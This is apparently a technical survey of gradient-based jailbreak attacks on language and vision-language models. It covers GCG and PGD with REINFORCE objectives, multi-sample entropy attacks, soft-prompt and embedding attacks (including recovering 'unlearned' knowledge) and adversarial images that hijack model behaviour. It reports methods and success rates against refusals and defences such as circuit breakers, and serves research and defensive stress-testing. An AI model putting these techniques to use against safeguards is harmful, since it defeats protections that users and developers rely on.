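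GCG uses its objective twice, first to shortlist token swaps by their gradient and then to choose among the candidates it tests. Geisler and colleagues varied these two steps separately on Llama 3 8B. Random swaps with REINFORCE selection beat ordinary GCG by a large margin, and gradients from the affirmative target were good enough when REINFORCE was used for selection. Much of GCG's improvement therefore came from better selection. PGD takes one gradient step at a time and has no candidates to choose from, so it depends more on the quality of the gradient.

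The largest relative gains were against circuit breakers, a training method meant to break off harmful answers partway. On Llama 3 8B with this defence, GCG's success rate rose from 2% to 23% when REINFORCE replaced the affirmative target. Geisler and colleagues also used responses from successful attacks on the undefended model as seeds and reached 50%, but only on the requests for which such a response existed. The often-quoted jump from 2% to 50% therefore reflects better seeds and a selected set of requests as well as the new objective. A fairer comparison, using AdvPrefix openings in both attacks, gave 14% with the fixed-target objective and 48% with REINFORCE. Even then, the defended model often began to stutter late in its responses, so those judged successful were not always fluent.

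Xiu and colleagues later tested REINFORCE against their own attack, using 300 steps and 100 requests from another benchmark, AdvBench. REINFORCE raised GCG's success rate from 27% to 54% on Vicuna 7B, from 19% to 64% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 22% to 65% on Mistral 7B, but lowered it from 42% to 27% on Llama 3 8B. Geisler and colleagues had found that REINFORCE doubled GCG's rate on Llama 3 8B. They had used 500 steps, and Xiu and colleagues' scorer also required responses to be relevant, useful and coherent, so either difference could explain the conflict.

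### Cost

In Geisler and colleagues' timing tests, adding REINFORCE made a PGD step take 33.3 times as long and a GCG step 9.4 times as long. An ordinary GCG step on Llama 3 8B took 1.3 seconds, including 1.2 seconds to test 512 candidate prompts. With REINFORCE, the step took 2.6 seconds when the responses were short refusals and 13.2 seconds when they were long and successful. Of those 13.2 seconds, generating responses took 3.4 and testing the candidates against these longer responses took 8.9. An ordinary PGD step tests no candidates and generates no text, so adding generation lengthens it by a much larger factor.

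Slower steps can still be worthwhile if the attack needs fewer of them. On Llama 3 8B, both REINFORCE attacks had higher success rates than ordinary GCG at most time budgets, even though GCG could run for up to 5,000 steps. The comparison didn't include ordinary PGD, so it doesn't show whether the extra time per step is worthwhile for PGD.

### Dependence on the judge

An attacker who maximises a judge's score may find responses that fool the judge. The PGD experiments give some evidence of this. To save memory, Geisler and colleagues used a smaller judge during the attack, then scored the results with HarmBench's main judge. On Gemma 1.1 2B, with responses of 128 tokens, the smaller judge counted 96% of the REINFORCE attacks as successful and the main judge counted 70%, a gap of 26 points. With the affirmative target, which doesn't use a judge during the attack, the figures were 66% and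 58%, a gap of 8 points. When the main judge scored responses of 512 tokens, the REINFORCE figure rose to 82%, so part of the gap came from responses that needed more than 128 tokens to count as successful.

The GCG experiments used the main judge for both purposes, so they offer no such check. Beyer and colleagues examined GCG's responses with another judge, StrongREJECT, which gives a graded score and is designed to produce few false positives. They found that GCG mainly reduced refusals. Among the responses that weren't refusals, the share that were seriously harmful hardly changed during the attack. They had expected this with the affirmative target, which is meant only to elicit compliance, but REINFORCE-GCG showed nearly the same pattern, which they could not explain. The judge's reward was supposed to favour better answers over merely compliant ones, so more of REINFORCE's success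 may come from suppressing refusals than its derivation would lead one to expect.

### Counting more than one response

All the success rates in the table above come from one greedy response per request. Suppose a prompt produces a recipe in 5% of sampled responses and a refusal in the rest. Greedy decoding will probably return a refusal, so the test records a failure, just as it would for a prompt that never produces a recipe. But someone who samples 50 responses gets at least one recipe with probability $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or 92%.

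Beyer and colleagues proposed an objective that raises the entropy of the distribution over the first response token, excluding control tokens such as the one that ends a response. If a refusal almost always begins with "I", higher entropy makes other openings more common, and some of them lead to an answer. The objective therefore suits an attacker who can sample repeatedly. "I" may still be the most likely first token, and then the greedy response remains a refusal.

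The objective was tested with GCG on 100 HarmBench requests. After five steps on Llama 3.1 8B, the entropy objective produced at least one success within 50 samples for 64% of requests, compared with 46% for the affirmative target. With only one response counted per request, the rates were 23% and 22%.

Sampling alone accounts for much of this. With no adversarial suffix, at least one of 50 samples succeeded for 46% of requests, so five steps towards the affirmative target had added nothing. Taking 1,000 samples without a suffix raised the success rate to only 65%, about the same as five steps of the entropy attack with 50 samples.

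The affirmative target caught up as the attacks ran longer. The table gives success rates after 250 steps.

| Model | Affirmative, 1 response | Entropy, 1 response | Affirmative, 50 responses | Entropy, 50 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 6% | 87% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 29% | 79% | 84% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 1% | 11% | 7% |
| Llama 2 7B with deeper safety training | 4% | 1% | 52% | 55% |

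The number of responses also changes which model looks safer. With the affirmative target, Gemma 3 1B resisted attack better than Llama 3.1 8B on a single response, but worse over 50. The last row shows a model that Qi and colleagues trained to return to a refusal even after it has begun to comply. It looks almost immune on one response, but each attack succeeds on more than half the requests within 50 responses. Beyer and colleagues suggest that the model learned to recover only from certain kinds of compliant opening, and that the entropy attack elicits other kinds.

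Sampling also takes little computation. By one estimate, a GCG step takes as much computation as generating 92 responses of 256 tokens, and a REINFORCE-GCG step as much as generating 392, so drawing 50 responses takes less than one more step of either attack. The main drawback is that the judge's errors accumulate. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless responses as harmful, a set of 50 harmless responses has a 39% chance of containing a false success. Tests that sample many responses therefore need a much more accurate judge than single-response tests do.

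### Backpropagating through the response

REINFORCE uses the judge's score but not its gradient. Wichers, Denison and Beirami (2024), in *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming*, made the whole path from prompt to score differentiable, so that backpropagation could show how each part of the response should change. The obstacle is again the sampling of whole tokens. They replaced it with the Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise $g_i$ to the log-probability of each token and applies a softmax with temperature $\tau$:

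$$\tilde{y}_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log p_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log p_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

Suppose "blue", "grey" and "green" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the noise values are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3, and $\tau$ is 0.5. The result is (0.892, 0.065, 0.043), a mixture that is mostly "blue". Different noise might have made it mostly "grey". The model and the judge both take the mixture of embeddings as their next input. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the mixture approaches a real sampled token, but the gradients become harder to use.

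Wichers and colleagues attacked a two-billion-parameter version of LaMDA, a Google dialogue model. Their prompts had six tokens. They limited the responses to four tokens during the attack because the gradient has to pass back through every generated token. Afterwards, they converted the prompts to real tokens and had the model generate 15 tokens.

In the basic version, the judge scored the prompt and response together. It counted 71% of the attacks as successful, but a larger, independent judge counted only 33%. Some prompts had triggered the first judge even when the response was harmless. Hiding the prompt from the judge during the attack prevented this, and raised the success rate from 12% to 57% when the independent judge scored only the responses. A model trained by reinforcement learning to write attack prompts scored 12% on the same measure. But against a version of LaMDA with extra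 safety training, hiding the prompt lowered the success rate from 20% to 3%.

Unlike REINFORCE, this method needs a judge that is differentiable and accepts mixtures of the attacked model's tokens, which rules out fixed rules, human ratings and models behind a text interface. The gradient is exact only for the softened response, which the model never produces in normal use. REINFORCE scores real text and can handle 128 tokens, but it gets only one number per response.

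### Reweighting the responses

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood*, connected the expected reward to ordinary target-based attacks. Dividing the REINFORCE gradient by $J(x)$ gives

$$\nabla_x \log J(x) = \sum_y \frac{p(y \mid x)\, R(y)}{J(x)}\, \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $\pi(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x) R(y) / J(x)$ is the model's own distribution reweighted by the reward. In the pancake example, the refusal, joke and recipe had probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. Under $\pi$ they have probabilities of 0, 0.29 and 0.71. Maximising the expected reward is therefore the same, at each step, as drawing a target from $\pi$ and making it more likely. An attack with a fixed target behaves as if $\pi$ put all its weight on one response and never changed.

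For a single prompt, taking the logarithm of the success probability changes the length of the gradient but not its direction or the best input. The logarithm matters when one suffix has to work on many prompts. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* shows that common training algorithms differ in which function of the success probability they average over questions. A plain average gives every prompt the same influence per unit of probability, while averaging the logarithm gives a prompt that succeeds 1% of the time 50 times as much influence as one that succeeds half the time.

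Sampling from $\pi$ directly is as hard as finding successful responses, so OPUR, a method by Xu, Wang and colleagues, constructs substitutes. It attacks agents, which are language models that can use tools, usually to make them call a particular tool. At each step, OPUR samples up to three responses and looks for places where the model already gives the tool's name a fairly high probability. It inserts the name there, keeps the most promising results as targets and then swaps tokens much as GCG does. These edited responses aren't samples from $\pi$, so the identity motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it follows the right gradient.

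On Llama 3.1 8B, OPUR succeeded in 75% of cases on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, compared with 51% for REINFORCE-GCG and 38% for GCG. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the rates were 27%, 7% and 0%. On InjecAgent, where the attack arrives in text that the agent reads while working, OPUR led REINFORCE-GCG by only 49% to 47%. When Xu and colleagues sampled one response per step instead of three, OPUR's success rate on AgentHarm fell to 57%, which removed about three-quarters of its lead over REINFORCE-GCG.

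## How does the attack work on embeddings and images?

Gradient steps require an input that can change by small amounts, such as pixels or token embeddings. An attacker who can supply either of these directly can run the update rule unchanged, without converting the result back into text.

### Balls and their projections

The usual allowed set is a ball, which contains every input within some distance $r$ (the radius) of the original. Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals*, a survey of attacks on models that take both images and text, write the limit as $\lVert \delta \rVert_p \le \epsilon$, where $\delta$ is the change to the input and $p$ selects the measure of distance. The two common choices are

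$$\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le r \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lVert \delta \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \le r.$$

The L-infinity ball limits each coordinate separately. The L2 ball limits the length of the whole change, so a large change to one coordinate leaves less for the others. Their projections are

$$\delta_i \leftarrow \min\{r, \max\{-r, \delta_i\}\} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \delta \leftarrow \delta \cdot \min\{1,\; r / \lVert \delta \rVert_2\}.$$

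Suppose the radius is 0.05 and a gradient step produces the change (0.06, 0.08). The L-infinity projection clips this to (0.05, 0.05), and clipping can alter the direction of the change, as it does here. The original change has an L2 length of 0.10, so the L2 projection halves it to (0.03, 0.04), which keeps its direction.

Rescaling gives the nearest point in the ball because of the triangle inequality. The proposed point lies $\lVert \delta \rVert_2$ from the centre and every point of the ball lies within $r$ of it, so every point of the ball is at least $\lVert \delta \rVert_2 - r$ from the proposed point, and the rescaled point is exactly that far away.

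Pixels must also stay between 0 and 1. With an L2 ball, the attacker can rescale the change to fit the ball, then clip each pixel to that range. Clipping can only shrink the change to each pixel, so the picture stays inside the ball, though it may not be the allowed picture nearest to the one before rescaling.

Radii in the two measures are not comparable. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing each of them by 8/255 gives an L2 length of 12.2.

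### Adding vectors after the prompt

In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) put no limit on the embeddings, so the projection does nothing. They appended up to 20 extra vectors to the instruction and left its own embeddings unchanged, because changing those risked overfitting and worse text. They lowered the cross-entropy of an affirmative target with signed gradient steps, which were the most stable of the five optimisers they tried. They never turned the vectors back into tokens, so the attack has no text version.

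Schwinn and colleagues attacked individual requests on four open models of about seven billion parameters. Almost every attack produced a response without a refusal phrase at some point during the optimisation (the lowest rate was 99.4%). On Llama 2, the rate was 68.5% when they counted only the response at the step where the target first appeared. The target appeared after nine steps on average, which they put at four orders of magnitude faster than comparable searches over tokens.

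They also tested a version of Llama 2 that its developers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The original model answered 34.5% of 55 questions about the books correctly, and the "unlearned" one 3.6%. Adding a single vector, the same for every question, raised the unlearned model's score to 30.9%. The attack's targets didn't contain the answers, so the knowledge must have come from the weights. But the attack had many attempts at each question, while the original model had one. Sampling the unlearned model 100 times per question without the attack recovered 27.8%, so most of the knowledge was accessible through repeated questioning alone.

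### Why one attack clips its embeddings

Running an unlimited attack for longer can lower its success rate. *Continuous Embedding Attacks via Clipped Inputs in Jailbreaking Large Language Models* (2024) uses only free vectors as input, with no question, and optimises them to make the model's response begin with a fixed target. With 40 vectors on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the success rate fell from 83% after 100 steps to 62% after 1,000. In one test with 100 vectors, it fell from 72% to 18%. A response counted as a success if it began with the target, contained no refusal and did not repeat itself too much. After many steps, the model tended to produce the target and then repeat itself, which the loss does not penalise because it covers only the target.

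The remedy is a projection. After each step, the attack clips coordinate $h$ of every vector to the interval

$$[\,\mu_h - \alpha \sigma_h,\;\; \mu_h + \alpha \sigma_h\,],$$

where $\mu_h$ and $\sigma_h$ are the mean and standard deviation of that coordinate over the model's vocabulary. If the mean is 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.02 and $\alpha$ is 5, the coordinate must stay between −0.09 and 0.11. This is a box like the L-infinity ball, but its centre is the average token instead of an original input, and each coordinate has its own width.

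With a box of $\alpha = 5$, the 40-vector attack still succeeded 83% of the time after 1,000 steps. With only one vector, the same box cut the success rate from 88% to 8%. The one-vector attack needed a much looser box ($\alpha = 20$) to reach 95%, because the single vector has to change the model's output on its own.

By Chebyshev's inequality, at least 96% of the vocabulary lies within five standard deviations of the mean in any one coordinate, so clipping to the box only rules out extreme values. It does not keep the vectors near real tokens.

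### Changing the prompt's own embeddings

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, did what Schwinn and colleagues had avoided, and altered the embeddings of the prompt itself. If $E_0$ holds the original embeddings and $E$ the altered ones, the attack minimises

$$L(E) + \lambda \lVert E - E_0 \rVert_2^2,$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy of a target. The second term is a penalty, which makes large changes costly without forbidding them. The runs were also short. With their settings, 100 steps can move each coordinate by only about 0.03 in total.

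Afterwards, Li and colleagues replaced each altered vector with the token whose embedding pointed in the most similar direction. This always returned the exact original prompt on all four models they tested.

Two inputs that decode to the same text can get different responses because a token's embedding is a single point, while infinitely many other vectors are closer to it than to any other token's embedding. Suppose "red" has the embedding (1, 0) and "blue" has (0, 1). The vector (0.9, 0.2) is nearest to "red", but the model computes with (0.9, 0.2) and may respond differently. Replacing the vector with the embedding of "red" removes the attack. Li and colleagues correctly describe the attack as invisible in the prompt, which also means that typing the prompt into a chatbot has no unusual effect.

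The text stayed unchanged with a penalty, but the penalty does not guarantee this. A projection could guarantee it by keeping the perturbed vector within an L2 ball around the token's embedding. If the ball's radius is less than half the distance from that embedding to its nearest neighbour, no vector in the ball is closer to another token.

The table compares this attack with the appended vectors of Schwinn and colleagues on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. Li and colleagues checked whether each response contained a refusal phrase and, separately, whether two AI judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both rated it harmful.

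| Model | Appended vectors, no refusal phrase | Appended vectors, both judges | Altered prompt, no refusal phrase | Altered prompt, both judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 69.8% | 46.2% | 70.6% | 78.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.6% | 49.2% | 59.6% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 18.9% | 18.3% | 38.7% | 72.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.7% | 18.1% | 88.3% | 75.6% |

Checking for refusal phrases and judging harmfulness can give very different results. On Llama 3.2, the appended vectors removed refusal phrases from 83% of responses, but both judges rated only 18% as harmful. This makes the near-perfect rates in *Soft Prompt Threats* hard to interpret, since they also rely on refusal phrases. The phrase check can also miss harmful answers, because they may include a warning that something is illegal. Altering the prompt sometimes failed in stranger ways. One response began with the target for a dangerous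 request but then listed flour, water, salt and baking powder.

The table doesn't show that altering existing embeddings is better than adding new ones, because Li and colleagues gave their own attack up to four passes per request, each with a different target, such as one that leads into a numbered list. After the first pass on Llama 2, 21.7% of responses lacked a refusal phrase, about half the rate for appended vectors. They measured each pass only by refusal phrases, so the effect of the extra passes on the judged rates is unclear. On a second benchmark, HarmBench, the judged rates for their attack were lower, between 37.5% and 50%.

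### How much output one vector controls

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how many output tokens an attacker can dictate exactly. He took a context of random tokens, freely changed the vectors of the first $a$ of them, and optimised these towards a random sequence of target tokens. For each $a$, he found the target length $t_{\max}$ at which half of the attacks succeeded. The relationship was close to a straight line:

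$$t_{\max} = \kappa a$$

The constant $\kappa$ is the number of output tokens that each attacked vector controls. In the Pythia family of open models, it was 24 for the model with 70 million parameters and about 120 for the one with 1.4 billion. When one change had to work for $n$ contexts at once, each with its own target, the length fell to $\kappa a / n$.

Fort explained the constant by counting bits. In the smallest Pythia model, a vector has 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits. One token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 takes 15.6 bits to specify, so 24.2 tokens take 378 bits. The attacker therefore needs about 22 bits of input for each bit of output. This ratio stayed between 15 and 25 across the Pythia models, which suggests that $\kappa$ grows in proportion to the dimension of the vectors.

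The proportion is only approximate. The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model had longer vectors than the 1.4-billion one but a lower $\kappa$, 105, and Microsoft's Phi-1 needed 49 bits of input per bit of output. These were small models even in 2023. The law also concerns exact control over random tokens, so it is weak evidence of how easily an attacker can get a coherent answer.

An attacked vector's control over the output weakened slowly as the distance between them grew. In the 70-million-parameter model, putting up to 100 ordinary tokens between them made no visible difference. With 2,000 tokens in between, one vector still controlled about eight output tokens.

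### Why not fine-tune the model instead?

Someone who can feed raw vectors into a model usually has its weights, and could instead train it to stop refusing. The embedding attack therefore adds little to the threat that person already poses.

Schwinn and colleagues compared fine-tuning Llama 2 with optimising one set of adversarial vectors on 130 requests. Fine-tuning for 50 iterations gave a success rate of 88.8% on requests outside the training set. The vectors matched that rate after 30 iterations and reached 93.6% after 90, using a quarter of the memory. Both methods need few computing resources, so the saving would rarely affect what a malicious user could do.

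These attacks are useful for testing. Schwinn and colleagues propose using them to find a model's vulnerabilities before release, and Li and colleagues call strong attacks "stress tests" for defences. Every text prompt is also a sequence of embeddings, so the best unrestricted embeddings of a given length score at least as well as the best text of that length. A developer can use the attacks to check quickly whether the weights still contain something that training was meant to remove. The test is deliberately pessimistic, since a successful attack may use vectors far from those of any real text.

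The objection also assumes that whoever supplies the vectors controls the model. Fort noted two exceptions: retrieval systems that encode documents as vectors and insert them directly, and models that do the same with images. An outsider can't choose those vectors freely but can choose the document or image that produces them.

### From pixels to output

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors, a small network called a projector maps those vectors into the space of token embeddings, and the language model processes them alongside the text. All three parts are differentiable, so backpropagation can compute the gradient of the output probabilities with respect to the pixels.

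In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) attacked open models through their image input to make them produce short toxic phrases. They started from images of random noise and used PGD to minimise the cross-entropy of the phrase, for up to 500 steps. The attack succeeded every time on every model they tried. They set the radius too large to impose any real limit, then measured how far each image had moved from its starting point. The mean L2 distance was 0.86 for LLaVA, between 2.5 and 2.7 for two versions of MiniGPT-4, and 3.91 for LLaMA Adapter. For a 224 × 224 picture with values from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.86 spread evenly would change each value by about half a brightness level on a 0 to 255 scale.

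Carlini and colleagues counted any response that contained the target phrase, which is a low bar. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, asked whether one image could make a model comply with requests that the attack had never used. Their objective contained no requests at all. They chose 66 derogatory sentences $y_i$ and ran 5,000 steps of PGD on

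$$\min_{x \in C} \sum_{i=1}^{66} -\log p(y_i \mid x).$$

The researchers altered a photograph of a panda within L-infinity radii of 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255, and also ran an unlimited version from random noise. They then gave MiniGPT-4 each image together with 40 harmful requests, sampled ten responses to each request and read every response. With the plain panda, the model complied with 50.1% of requests about violence and crime. With the three altered pandas, it complied with 80.0%, 87.3% and 81.3%, respectively. The attack therefore worked well beyond the 66 sentences used to optimize the images, though the model already complied often without it. For a LLaVA model with stronger safety training, tested on a separate set of prompts designed to elicit toxic text, the share of continuations that a classifier flagged rose from 9.2% to 52.3%.

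The rate for violence and crime fell when the radius grew from 32/255 to 64/255. A larger radius cannot worsen the best achievable loss, but this objective measures only the fit to the 66 sentences, so it is inconsistent in the same way as the affirmative target.

### Making an image act like a prompt

The attacks above needed examples of the text the attacker wanted the model to produce. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) instead specified the behaviour with an instruction, such as a text telling the model that the Eiffel Tower is now in Rome. They sought an image that would make the model respond as if it had read that text.

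Let $s$ be the instruction, $c$ a user's message and $x_0$ an ordinary image. The objective compares the model's output distribution with the text present to its distribution with only the altered image $x$:

$$\min_{x \in C} \sum_{c} H\big(p(\cdot \mid x_0, s + c),\; p(\cdot \mid x, c)\big), \qquad H(q, p) = -\sum_i q_i \log p_i$$

The attack computes the cross-entropy $H(q, p)$ at each token of the response the model gives when the text is present, and sums the results over a large set of everyday messages. $H(q, p)$ is the entropy of $q$, which is fixed, plus the KL divergence from $p$ to $q$, so the loss is lowest when the two distributions match.

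Suppose the text gives "blue", "grey" and "green" probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), while the image gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The loss is 0.89 nats, of which 0.80 is entropy and 0.09 is the remaining mismatch. An ordinary fixed target would use only the most likely word, "blue", and push its probability towards 1. Matching the full distribution gives more information per message, which matters because most everyday messages have nothing to do with the Eiffel Tower. For those messages, the instruction hardly changes the words of the answer, but it still shifts the probabilities slightly.

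Bailey and colleagues also tried three behaviours with ordinary fixed targets: replying to any message with one exact sentence, repeating the user's message inside an email command, and complying with harmful requests. The table gives success rates on the version of LLaVA built on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, for messages that the attack had not used.

| L-infinity radius | Exact sentence | Email command | Harmful requests | Eiffel Tower in Rome |
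|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| 1/255 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 92% | 10% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 40% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 64% | 85% |

The fixed-target attacks almost always failed at a radius of 2/255 but mostly succeeded at 4/255. The Eiffel Tower image needed a far larger radius, and reached 70% at 64/255, though that test had only 20 questions, so each answer counts for 5%. The image also affected answers beyond the false claim itself, as when the model was asked which river runs beside the tower and named the Tiber.

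With no limit, success on harmful requests dropped to 64%. Bailey and colleagues suspected that the image had overfitted to the affirmative target, much as the unclipped embeddings did.

They also tried limiting the allowed set to changes within a square patch at a fixed place in the picture. The projection lets the patch's pixels take any valid value and resets all the others. A 60 × 60 patch, about 7% of the picture, made the model produce the exact sentence 95% of the time. When the patch could appear anywhere, it had to cover about half the picture to do as well.

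### Results on newer models

Later attacks kept the same basic method. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues, 2025) optimised a single image towards an affirmative target and reported success rates of up to 93% on SafeBench, a set of harmful requests. Such high rates depend heavily on having the gradients of the model being attacked. In *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026), images worked every time on the version of MiniGPT-4 used to make them, but only 7.84% of the time on the newer Qwen2.5-VL.

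The attacker may not need gradients through the language model. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) backpropagated through only the vision encoder, which held between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the four models they attacked. For a targeted attack, they moved the encoder's output for one picture towards its output for another, for example to make the model describe a tank as an ambulance. For an untargeted attack, they moved the output as far as possible from its original value. Like attacks that maximise the KL divergence, the untargeted attack has to start from a slightly altered input, so they added faint noise to the picture.

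After 50 steps with an L-infinity radius of 0.05, or about 13/255, the success rates were:

| Model | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision 3.2 2B | 99.8% | 41.2% |
| FastVLM 7B | 99.8% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 93.7% | 9.2% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 2.0% |

An untargeted attack counted as a success if a judge decided that the new description differed in meaning from the old one, so almost any error was enough. The targeted attack had to turn one randomly chosen picture into another. Quadrupling the radius raised Qwen's targeted success rate to 25.0% but left Phi's below 2%. Bailey and colleagues reported much higher targeted rates at 4/255, but they optimised the response itself, for up to 12 hours per image on an older model. The low rates here therefore don't show that newer models resist a full attack.

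Tiny changes to an image can still have large effects inside recent models. *Mind the Spike* (2026) describes attacks on spikes, the unusually large activations that some image tokens produce in models such as Qwen3-VL (4 to 32 billion parameters). With a radius of 1/255, the attacks created or removed spikes in at least 93% of attempts on the Qwen3-VL models, but the models' accuracy on questions about the images changed by at most three percentage points. Because the attacks targeted the activations rather than the answers, these results don't show how small a radius would be enough to control what the models write.

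## Why is text harder to attack with gradients than images?

Text can't change a little at a time the way pixels and embeddings can. If a model has $V$ tokens in its vocabulary and the attacker controls $L$ positions, the allowed set consists of $V^L$ separate sequences with nothing in between. Falcon 7B Instruct has about 65,000 tokens, so a 20-token suffix has about $1.8 \times 10^{96}$ possible sequences.

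Stored images are discrete, like text, because each colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255. But neighbouring levels are only 1/255 apart on a 0-to-1 scale and have almost the same effect on the model. The attacker can therefore treat brightness as continuous, take steps of 0.02 (about five levels) and round at the end, which moves each value by at most half a level. The number of possible sequences is not the main difficulty with text, since a 224 × 224 image has $256^{150{,}528}$ possible versions, far more than there are suffixes.

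Unlike pixel values, token numbers have no meaningful order. The token numbered just after "blue" might be a fragment of a chemical name. Any two different one-hot vectors are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so replacing "blue" with "navy" is as large a change as replacing it with "seven".

### Mixtures and the relaxation gap

An attacker can create points between real tokens by using relaxed tokens, which are weighted mixtures of real ones. The model then receives the average of their embeddings, with the same weights. This makes gradient steps possible, but the model's response to a mixture may not resemble its response to any token in it.

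In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) fed several open models mixtures of "apples" and "bananas". When they asked Llama 3 8B whether the mixture was red, the answer changed smoothly from yes to no as the share of "bananas" increased. But when they asked for the mixture's most common colour, the answer for intermediate mixtures was green rather than red or yellow. Gemma 1 and Mistral behaved the same way.

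An attacker whose target was "green" might therefore succeed with the mixture and fail with real text. Suppose the mixture gives "green" a probability of 0.5, a loss of 0.69 nats. Discretisation replaces the mixture with its heaviest token, "apples", which gives "green" a probability of only 0.1, a loss of 2.30 nats. The difference, 1.61 nats, is the relaxation gap:

$$\text{gap} = L(\text{real tokens}) - L(\text{relaxed input})$$

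A half-and-half mixture of two token embeddings can have a lower loss than either token because the loss is not linear in the embedding. If it were, the mixture's loss would be the average of the two tokens' losses, so one of the tokens would always do at least as well. Language models are trained only on real tokens, so nothing in training makes them respond sensibly to mixtures. The attack also searches for the lowest-loss mixtures, so it favours any that produce responses no real token would.

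Wen, Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, give some idea of how much accuracy is lost when a prompt must consist of real tokens. They optimised prompts to help GPT-2 Large classify sentences as positive or negative. Accuracy was 80.8% with no added prompt, 88.3% with the best prompt made of real tokens and 93.4% with free embeddings. They optimised the two kinds of prompt separately. Optimising free embeddings and then replacing them with the nearest real tokens does worse, and Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which this strongly reduced performance. Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, make the same criticism of later attacks that convert to text only at the end, because the conversion loses precision gained during the optimisation. The 2024 attack by Geisler and colleagues also uses mixtures of tokens, but keeps them close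 to single tokens throughout.

### Snapping to the nearest token

The attacker can avoid mixtures by allowing only real token embeddings. If $E$ is the set of these embeddings, the projection $\mathrm{Proj}_E$ replaces each vector with the nearest embedding in $E$.

Suppose there are only two tokens, with embeddings (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the loss depends only on the horizontal coordinate $s$:

$$L(s) = 1 - s + 2s^2$$

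At (0, 0) the loss is 1 and the slope is −1, so moving right lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.3, the attack moves to (0.3, 0). The nearest allowed point is still (0, 0), so the projection undoes the step. The gradient has not changed, so every later step is undone in the same way.

With a step size of 0.6, the attack moves to (0.6, 0), and projection then moves it to the token at (1, 0). Extrapolating linearly from the slope at the start gives a loss of 0 there, but the actual loss is 2. The slope at (1, 0) is 3, so the next step goes 1.8 to the left, to (−0.8, 0), and projection returns the attack to (0, 0). The attack then alternates between the two tokens forever.

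In general, let the attack start at token $x$ with gradient $g$ and step size $a$. Comparing the distances from $x - a g$ to $x$ and to another token $e$ shows that $e$ is closer only if

$$-g \cdot (e - x) > \frac{\lVert e - x \rVert_2^2}{2a}.$$

The left side is the gradient's estimate of how much the swap lowers the loss. In the example, the left side is 1 and the right side is $1/(2a)$, so the attack makes the swap only if the step size $a$ exceeds 0.5.

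Standard optimisation theory also guarantees that a projected step never raises the loss if the step size is at most $1/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the most the slope can change per unit of distance. In the example, the slope changes by 4 per unit, so the limit is 0.25, which is too small to reach the other token. Many steps within the limit add up to a large change on pixels, but nearest-token projection undoes each step that doesn't reach another token.

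### Early attacks on text classifiers

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, ran into this problem when they attacked a network that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. They noted that "the set of legitimate word embeddings is finite", so they could not move a word's vector freely. Their dictionary had 10,000 words, each with a vector of 128 numbers. For a chosen word in the review, they computed the sign of the gradient along each coordinate and picked the dictionary word whose difference from the original best matched those signs. They continued through the review until the label changed.

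This rule ignores distance, so a short step cannot leave it stuck on the original word, but it may choose a word so far away that the gradient poorly predicts its effect. It still made the network misclassify all 2,000 training reviews, changing an average of 9.18 words out of 71.06. In one negative review, replacing the opening "I" with "Excellent" was enough to change the classification. However, the network was weak, since it had learned its training reviews perfectly but classified only 78% of new ones correctly.

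Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2022), in *Block-Sparse Adversarial Attack to Fool Transformer-Based Text Classifiers*, used a gradient step followed by a projection onto the token with the most similar direction. To change few words, they added a penalty to the loss:

$$\alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert r_i \rVert_2$$

Here $r_i$ is the change to the embedding of token $i$. Because the penalty adds up lengths rather than squared lengths, it tends to leave most tokens unchanged. The attack starts with a large $\alpha$ and lowers $\alpha$ if it finds no adversarial sentence.

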